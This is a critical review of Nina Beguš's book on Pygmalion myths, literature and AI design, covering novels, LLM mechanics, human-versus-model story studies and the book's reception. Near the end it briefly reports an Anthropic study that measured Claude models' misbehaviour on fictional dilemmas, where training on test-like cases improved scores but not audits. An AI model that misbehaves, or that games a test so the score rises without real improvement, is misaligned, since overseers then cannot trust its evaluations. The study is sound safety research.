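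Her main opponent is the linguist Emily Bender, who argued with Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string together likely sequences without reference to meaning. Beguš agrees that the models don't understand what they produce, but disagrees that they therefore lack language. She points out that poetry can work through sound with little explicit meaning. This example is weaker than it looks, because a poet who writes nonsense still chooses it for its effect on somebody.

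### Frankenstein's creature and Helen

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family and then reads Milton, Plutarch and Goethe. Beguš calls him a writer who passes "the ultimate Turing test", though in the novel he tells his story aloud and an explorer writes it down. She also says that people reject him without exception, but he passes with the family's blind father, who can judge him only by his words and listens kindly until the others come home and see him.

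A neural network is in the same position in Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995). A scientist named Lentz builds it, while Rick, a fictional version of Powers, teaches it language and literature. It babbles, learns two-word sentences and demands more stories. When it asks whether it is a boy or a girl, Rick says it is a little girl, hoping he is right, and names her Helen. Her final test is an English exam on lines from *The Tempest* spoken by Caliban, who learned his language from the man who enslaved him. A human student wins with a postcolonial reading, but Helen has already decided to give up her artificial life.

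Beguš writes that such beings "are never granted the freedom of being other-than-human". The creature and Helen both receive a human education, which teaches them to want human company. People then judge them by human standards and find them lacking, the creature because his body is monstrous and Helen because she has no human body. Nobody offers them a different kind of standing, although the law already treats corporations and some rivers as persons. In Powers's novel, Lentz's wife, Audrey, is losing her memory, and others see her as a body without a mind. Her case, like those of the locked-in patients, shows that people can withhold personhood from humans too.

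The creature's strongest claim to a life of his own is his request for a mate of his own kind, which Frankenstein refuses. This request supports Beguš's reading better than his eloquence does. Helen is a harder case because everything she knows about the world comes from people, so it is hard to say what she would be if they left her free. The same is true of a language model. Shelley and Powers can tell readers that their characters suffer, but no author can settle whether a real network does.

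The engineer Blaise Agüera y Arcas worked on Google's language model while writing *Ubi Sunt* (2022), a loosely fictional book about one. He calls the model "she" and says that talking to it feels undeniably like talking to a person, but also that its personality "just boils down to some text". Beguš sees the model as another Galatea. His case is good evidence that technical knowledge does not protect an engineer from the Pygmalion myth, though his remark about text shows that he could feel the illusion and explain it at the same time.

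### Words without a subject

The fifth chapter explains how a machine can write without anyone composing the words. In 1913 the mathematician Andrey Markov copied out the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and counted the vowels. He found that the chance of the next letter being a vowel depended on the letter before it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same principle in 1948 to generate imitation English. Letters picked at random give gibberish, but the result gets steadily closer to English as the choice reflects first how often each letter is normally used and then which letters came before.

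A large language model applies this idea on an enormous scale. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Words with similar meanings have similar lists. A mechanism called attention calculates how relevant each token is to the others, even when they are far apart. The model then gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

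Beguš concludes that "there is enough information in language about language" for language to continue without a speaker. Structuralism, as she describes it, still required a subject and a world for signs to refer to, whereas a language model needs only the relations among its tokens. Nobody intends the resulting text or is committed to its truth. For example, she says a model would probably describe the sound of an iceberg more accurately than she could, though neither has heard one, because it draws on the observations of many people who have.

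Her point about commitment is sound for a program that only predicts text, because nothing in its training rewards sincerity. But she also says that the models have no internal model of how the world works, which does not follow from how they are trained. A network trained to predict the next token might build a model of the things that texts describe because doing so improves its predictions, and only research on its internal workings could settle whether it has. The iceberg example also counts against the idea that language is self-sufficient, since the accuracy comes from people who heard the ice.

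Her account best fits the text-only models of around 2020. She acknowledges that later training with human feedback could give a model some commitments but also make it more predictable. Elsewhere she says language models have autonomy and agency, without explaining what these mean if there is no subject.

### Two writers, two programs

In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatisator" (1953), an inventor builds a machine that writes fiction and pressures famous authors into selling their names. In a 2018 story by the Slovenian writer Andrej Tomažin, a jury suspects that AI wrote one of the works it is judging. It announces the winner and waits for an author to come on stage.

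Two real experiments took place in 2020. The German-Austrian novelist Daniel Kehlmann tried to write with CTRL, a program from the software company Salesforce. He had imagined something like C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, but found "an odd, cold, alien intelligence". He thought some of its sentences looked inspired, but it kept breaking down, and he published an essay about the attempt instead of a joint story. The American writer K Allado-McDowell used OpenAI's GPT-3 and published the exchanges as *Pharmako-AI* (2020). In a passage that Beguš quotes, human and machine sentences run together in the first person, about how it feels to see oneself through another and whose story this is.

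Beguš attributes the different outcomes mainly to attitude. Kehlmann wanted a more human partner, while Allado-McDowell treated the machine's difference as something to explore. She cites the philosopher Hannes Bajohr, who argues that the more people expect from AI, the more human they imagine it to be and the less they appreciate it for what it is.

A comparison of two writers who used different programs cannot support this conclusion. By Beguš's figures, CTRL had 1.73 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about a hundred times as many. She admits that the models are not comparable and that CTRL's breakdowns were part of the problem, but she still gives more weight to Kehlmann's expectations. Kehlmann called the experiment a success because he "really got to know non-human intelligence", so he did notice its strangeness. Each writer would have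 had to use both programs to separate the effect of the writers' attitudes from the effect of the programs.

Beguš's third chapter also discusses Vauhini Vara, who used GPT-3 to write about her sister's death. Its output became less clichéd as she gave it longer and more candid passages, so the writer's contribution evidently matters even with a good model. But Vara wanted help finding words, which has little to do with valuing a nonhuman perspective.

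### Pygmalion stories by people and models

In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2024) made a better controlled comparison by giving people and language models the same two story openings to continue. In one, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the other, a second human falls in love with the creation.

The human writers were 250 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They took part in June 2019, before they could have used a language model. Half received one opening and half the other. In March 2023 Beguš generated 40 stories with GPT-3.5 and 40 with GPT-4, again split equally between the two openings, and in May 2024 she added 50 from Meta's Llama 3.

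| Feature of the story | Human writers | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A woman creates the artificial human | 10% | 25% |
| The artificial human is male | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| The lovers are of the same sex | 7.3% | 12.5% |

GPT-4 produced all the same-sex relationships in the GPT stories and nearly all the female creators. Beguš assumes that OpenAI trained it to be more egalitarian, which is plausible, but she could not inspect the training. The models were much less inventive in their plots. A typical story began "Once upon a time", introduced a brilliant inventor in a futuristic city and ended with the lesson that love knows no boundaries. Only the human writers explored loneliness, grief and violence. The best human writers wrote far better than the models, and the weakest wrote about as well. Llama 3's stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's, although by 2024 GPT-4 was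 using more dialogue and sometimes real cities.

Beguš says the responses confirm that the Pygmalion myth pervades the imagination of both people and models. The design cannot show this, because the openings already contain the plot. The participants' stated influences are more informative. Ten named *Her*, eight *Ex Machina* and six *Frankenstein*, but only one named *Pygmalion*. If the myth reached these writers, it came mostly through recent films. She also found that GPT could fill in missing names from every film or series script she tried, so its training data probably included those scripts. They could therefore have influenced its stories, but only experiments that vary the stories in the training data could demonstrate this.

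The study is also limited because all the stories share one theme and the judgments of quality rest on Beguš's own reading. She generated some of the GPT stories in the same browser window, and one appeared to continue the story before it. Eight of the human responses were not fiction, and eleven contained copied material. Characters in the human stories were more racially diverse partly because a questionnaire asked the writers to specify race, while the models never mentioned it unprompted. The percentages describe models used in 2023, which companies have long since replaced.

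*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about formulaic plots on a much larger scale. The researchers asked five models for stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities, and collected 120,625 stories from each model. They then removed the words most strongly associated with a nationality until a trained classifier could no longer tell the nationalities apart, which took 9–17% of the vocabulary. The remaining texts shared more long runs of words than the original stories did, which suggests that the models had inserted local names and objects into a common template.

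This measure detects shared wording more directly than shared plots. Bhatt and colleagues also compared the models only with one another, so people given the same task might rely on stock phrases too. The five models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini, were small or already ageing. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt Beguš's hope that language models will offer writers a productive strangeness, since by default these models tended to produce similar writing. Her explanation is that training models to be safe and agreeable makes them worse at creative writing, but neither study compared models with and without that training.

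Beguš had also complained that the GPT stories lacked any particular culture. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when users ask for one. They recruited 108 people from 71 regions of India to check 540 stories by six models, and 88% of the stories misrepresented the culture in some way. The errors included clichés, misplaced customs, and faulty grammar and geography. They then turned the errors into factual questions, and the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. So a model could often supply the right detail when asked directly but still get it wrong in a story.

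## The programme for AI development and how reviewers judged the book

People usually notice faults such as formulaic plots and misplaced customs only after a model is in use. Beguš wants people who study literature, history and philosophy to look for these faults earlier, while engineers are still deciding what to build. In her conclusion, she turns the proposals from the ends of the chapters into a programme.

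### What scholars would contribute

Beguš names four ways for the humanities to approach science and engineering: history, the study of concepts, ethics and theory. Events and concepts arise in society whether or not anyone studies them, and scholars analyse them afterwards. Ethics and theory take deliberate effort, and she thinks they rest on the other two because they need definitions to start from. For example, people arguing about whether an assistant should have a memory will not settle the question if some mean stored files and others mean recollection. AI ethics reached technology companies in the 2010s, but Beguš reports a lot of frustration with its impact and thinks work on AI has to start with basic concepts.

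Her best example of such work concerns Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who called language an "imperfect, incomplete, and low-bandwidth serialization protocol" for thoughts, meaning a limited way to send what already exists in the mind. He also treats poetry as compressed information. Beguš contrasts this with the poet Percy Shelley's view that poetry transforms what it describes. The difference matters in practice because a researcher who shares LeCun's view has a reason to train machines on images and video rather than text.

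She is less careful with her own concepts. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, used the phrase "thought vectors" for the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent sentences. Beguš objects that this is not how machines think "because machines cannot think". Elsewhere she asks whether people should drop words such as "intelligent" and "creative" when they discuss machines. She prejudges the sort of question she wants scholars to examine by flatly asserting that machines cannot think.

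Digital humanities, a field that took shape in the 1990s, mostly brings computing to the study of texts and history. Beguš wants the humanities to influence AI development. They would give engineers room for experiments that a business would not normally fund, knowledge of where their ideas came from, and colleagues who join in the design work. Her precedent is in-vitro fertilisation, where she says the humanities contributed while the technology was still developing and bioethics was becoming established in universities. But bioethics gained much of its influence through committees and consent rules that doctors had to follow. Beguš proposes no equivalent for AI and relies on mutual respect, which may not be enough when a company faces a product deadline.

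Beguš's own example is also weak. She says her comparison of human and machine stories shows the humanities directly affecting how companies create language models. But the study evaluated finished commercial models, and she names no change that a company made in response. The study looks more like the criticism of already released models that she wants to get beyond.

### Designing a voice assistant

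A team designing a voice assistant for the home could start with history. Beguš traces robots to serfdom, virtual assistants to servants, and "virtual beings" (products designed for closeness) to simplified friendships and romances. The team might then ask why its assistant should sound obedient, and whether it is building a being or an agent. Beguš prefers "agent" because people expect a being to have consciousness and feelings, whereas an agent can develop on its own terms.

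She also lists questions for designers of virtual beings, and most of them apply here. She asks whether the product should seem real or fictional, whether it should show emotion, what it should remember, how much the user should control, and which conversations should be off limits. Her first chapter adds the question of whose speech the designers treat as standard.

Beguš gives no specification for a nonhuman assistant, so the alternatives below only illustrate where her questions might lead.

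| Choice | Familiar humanlike default | Possible alternative | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | A servant who is always willing | A control for a stated list of tasks | What to do if users want company |
| Voice | A warm young woman with a standard accent | A clear but plainly synthetic voice | Whether some users find it harder to follow |
| Memory | Recalls past talks as a friend would | A list that the user can read and delete | How long to keep it |
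| Reply to "I feel depressed" | "I'm sorry to hear that" | An offer to call a person or a helpline | Which reply does users more good |

The team could test some of this by describing the same assistant to some testers as a companion and to others as a tool, then comparing what each group confides to it and how much they trust its answers. Beguš points to research on priming in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that changing what people believe about an AI system can change how they interact with it.

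Beguš's instructions would help the team notice that replying "I'm sorry to hear that", which is more or less what ELIZA told its user in 1966, is a choice. But a plainer reply might prevent a false attachment and also leave an isolated person feeling worse, and she gives no way to weigh one against the other. Her exception for medical products is hard to apply, because a home assistant that reminds someone to take their tablets is partly medical. Her closest thing to a design rule is a remark that care technology needs only a rudimentary form of interaction that people can recognise. She doesn't say who should decide when the literary scholar and the product manager disagree, or what result would show that the nonhuman version had failed.

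### Teaching and comparative literature

Beguš wants science and engineering students to learn the history and concepts behind their technology, because their technical knowledge may soon go out of date. She writes that GPT-3.5 became widely available in 2022, only four years, the length of a degree, after GPT-2 in 2018. GPT-2 came out in 2019, as her fifth chapter says, but the shorter gap supports her argument.

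Klumbyte and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on such teaching in their description of design workshops for students of machine learning and human-computer interaction. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026) report in *Reciprocal Collaboration* that the students were open to critical ideas from the humanities but felt a tension between those ideas and computing's habit of focusing on results. Courses may therefore interest future engineers without changing what their employers reward.

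Beguš gives comparative literature a special role because its scholars work across languages. She complains that most criticism of technology is monolingual, and that literary scholars began studying AI seriously only after companies released language models to the public. She finds an early hint of the problem in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, where a character wants each factory to make robots of a different colour, nationality and language so that the robots can't conspire.

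Her later work develops this part of the programme most. In *World Wide Models*, an essay due to appear in *MFS Modern Fiction Studies* in 2027, Beguš (2026) argues that language models create a cultural encounter that is "massive, automated, and monolingual". Since the models can write in many languages, by "monolingual" she presumably means that the assumptions of one language dominate the rest. The earlier finding that models answered questions about Indian culture better in English than in Indian languages fits this description.

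To study the problem, Beguš borrows three ideas from research on world literature: macrostructure (patterns across very large numbers of texts), circulation (how works travel between cultures) and untranslatability (what is hard to carry over from one culture to another). Researchers could use them to ask whether a model's stories share one plot in every language, whose books are in its training data, and which words it replaces with a rough English equivalent. But her claim that literary tools are "indispensable" for culturally literate AI is too strong, since Bhagat and colleagues found hundreds of faulty stories by asking people from the regions concerned.

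The University of Exeter Press has also started a book series called Artificial Humanities, which Beguš edits. It covers biotechnology and neurotechnology as well as AI, and she invites work on non-Western philosophy and on archives in languages other than English. In mid-2026 the press was asking for proposals and had not listed any titles. It wants monographs for an academic audience and for "interested practitioners", so the series will probably do more to establish an academic field than to put scholars on design teams.

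The series description also traces the word "artificial" to the Latin for skill and making, and presents artificial systems as products of human culture rather than "alien intrusions". This emphasis differs from Beguš's advice to treat AI as fundamentally nonhuman. The two are compatible, since people can make something unlike themselves, but it is harder to call a language model fundamentally nonhuman if it is also an expression of human culture.

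### Working with engineers

Beguš blames both humanities scholars and AI researchers for the lack of collaboration between them. In her view, humanities scholars often lack technical knowledge and prefer judging to building, while AI researchers work towards benchmarks without noticing the values these contain. Klein, Walsh and colleagues (2025) agree with her criticism of AI researchers. They argue that even AI research that claims to use humanistic thinking engages little with humanities disciplines. They also want AI researchers to draw on skills beyond a general notion of "ethics", such as keeping archives and building theories.

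Collaboration between the disciplines faces practical obstacles even when there is goodwill. Cushing and colleagues describe projects in which a humanities scholar comments on ethics but has no say in the research direction, and others in which a computer scientist builds a tool for historians but learns nothing useful to computer science. Timetables leave little time to combine different approaches, and the disciplines reward different achievements. A literary scholar may need a monograph while an engineer needs a working system, and Beguš says little about how one project could produce both.

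Libraries, archives and museums, which started working together on digital access in the 1980s as personal computers spread, offer a more hopeful precedent. In a recent survey that Cushing and colleagues cite, librarians, archivists and curators didn't regard their jobs as similar. Those who recognised the difference saw it as a reason to collaborate more, because they expected to learn more from one another. But when managers used a merger to cut jobs, staff tended to keep to their own professions. Beguš wants scholars who know other disciplines well enough to work across them, and this experience suggests they should be able to do so without giving up their own discipline.

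A contribution also spreads more widely if engineers can use it without reading the theory. In 2020 Jo and Gebru, with backgrounds in history and computer science, argued that archivists' experience of collecting and labelling documents could improve machine learning data. In parallel, Gebru and others introduced datasheets, a template for dataset makers to record how they produced their data. Other researchers, including some in cultural heritage, have since adapted the idea. Beguš offers no comparable tool, although her questions about virtual beings could become one.

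### Stories as training material

Anthropic has tried something close to Beguš's idea, though its aim was to make its models' good behaviour carry over to situations unlike those in the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues, compares several kinds of training for older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

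The experiment is firmer evidence that fiction can affect AI than anything in Beguš's historical account, because the researchers chose the stories and then measured what the model did. It also supports her view that people should examine inherited stories while a system is still in development. But the experiment doesn't concern Pygmalion, and it doesn't show that fiction works best, because the near-zero result came from the training in giving advice.

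Anthropic's January 2026 constitution comes close to Beguš on another point. It presents Claude as a new kind of entity and encourages it not to assume that it resembles a human or the AIs of science fiction. But Anthropic also wants Claude to have a character with values people would recognise in a good person. One reason it gives is that people have long experience of humanlike minds and very little of alien ones, so moving further from the human than necessary is risky.

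That is a serious objection to Beguš's advice. She values the strangeness of machines mainly as a source of new ideas. She discusses the fear of machines taking over largely as a theme from films and novels, though she grants that it is not confined to fiction. She could reply that a machine can have humanlike values without a human voice, feelings or life story, since honesty requires none of these. Beguš doesn't draw this distinction, but it would let her keep most of her criticism of voice assistants and companions while accepting part of Anthropic's case.

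### What earlier scholars had done

Earlier work had already covered much of the book's subject. *AI Narratives* (2020), edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, followed stories about intelligent machines from Homer to the present and argued that these stories affect how people develop and judge AI. Julie Wosk's *My Fair Ladies* (2015) had connected Pygmalion stories with robots. Megan Ward's *Seeming Human* (2018) had compared Victorian novels with early AI, and Beguš credits it with showing how both pushed aside other ideas of selfhood by focusing on human likeness. Simone Natale and Lawrence Switzky had written about Shaw's *Pygmalion* and ELIZA.

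Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard had done a small study of what AI engineers read. Asimov was the most prominent author, and many of the engineers, especially in robotics, felt they had to know his work. On that evidence, Asimov has a better claim than Shaw to have influenced engineers. Beguš accepts that his influence deserves a full investigation, but gives him only part of a chapter.

Beguš adds the Slavic fiction, the comparison of patients' memoirs with science fiction, and the attempt to trace one myth from speaking machines to language models. Her programme for AI development is her most distinctive contribution, since most of these earlier scholars interpreted the relationship between stories and machines rather than asking to join design teams.

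### Endorsements and reviews

The University of Michigan Press's page for Beguš's book carries endorsements from three scholars of literature and media and one artist. N. Katherine Hayles thinks the book should be required reading for anyone interested in AI. Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan says it connects literary history with theories of AI, a link he says others had overlooked, though *AI Narratives* makes it doubtful that they had. Ward, the third scholar, calls its scope and ambition impressive. Beguš builds on work by both Hayles and Ward. The artist, Pierre Huyghe, who made the artwork on the cover, compares the book to a compass. The Artificiality Institute gave the book its 2025 Artificiality Book Award and later interviewed Beguš on its podcast.

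The press also quotes favourable lines from reviews. In *AI & Society*, Nana Ariel of Tel Aviv University calls the book "the most sustained and theoretically rigorous account to date" of how humanistic knowledge shapes AI. Ariel reads it as arguing that literature is a precondition of the technology. Beguš's own wording is more cautious, as she says culture explains only part of AI's direction. Ariel also expects scholars and AI designers to keep negotiating what artificial humanities is, which seems right because the programme still has so few procedures.

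Ling Zi, in *Configurations*, praises Beguš for treating cultural narratives as "infrastructural determinants of technical design". The word "determinants" suggests that narratives settle the design. Beguš concludes only that technical decisions are "partly conceptual, cultural, and behavioral", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

James E. Dobson, in *Critical AI*, places the book among many critiques of humanlike AI and thinks it stands out for using fiction as a warning about the disappointments and disasters that follow when people confuse machines with humans. Engineers can miss that warning, however. *Her* ends with Samantha leaving Theodore, yet the founder of Replika still wanted to build her. Beguš acknowledges that technologists often read fiction shallowly and proposes involving literary scholars in AI development. These scholars would understand the film's warning, but they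 could not make a company act on it.

S. Casey recommends the book in *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, as "invigorating and hopeful" for humanities scholars who want to engage with AI. Such scholars are the book's most likely readers, although Beguš also wrote it for artists and technologists. The Argentine newspaper *Clarín* reviewed it in May 2026.

The newsletter The One Percent Rule published an admiring review without reservations in January 2026. Its writer, Colin, draws a good lesson from the long history of Galateas, who were mute at first and could later speak only under certain conditions. The lesson is that fluent machines need not count as conscious, and people who struggle to speak are no less human. Colin also quotes Beguš's remark that responsibility for these technologies is "too big for the technologists to bear it alone", and adds that responsibility returns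 to the builders once people stop treating machines as nascent humans. This doesn't follow, because Beguš still calls the machine an agent, and a company could blame an agent that acts on its own.

The book gives few examples of useful software that doesn't imitate a person, but a reader's comment below the review describes one. The reader had worked with Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and found that having to think in its terms made their logic tighter. However, Coq's users have to learn a formal language first, and one of the main attractions of a machine that talks is that it spares people that effort.
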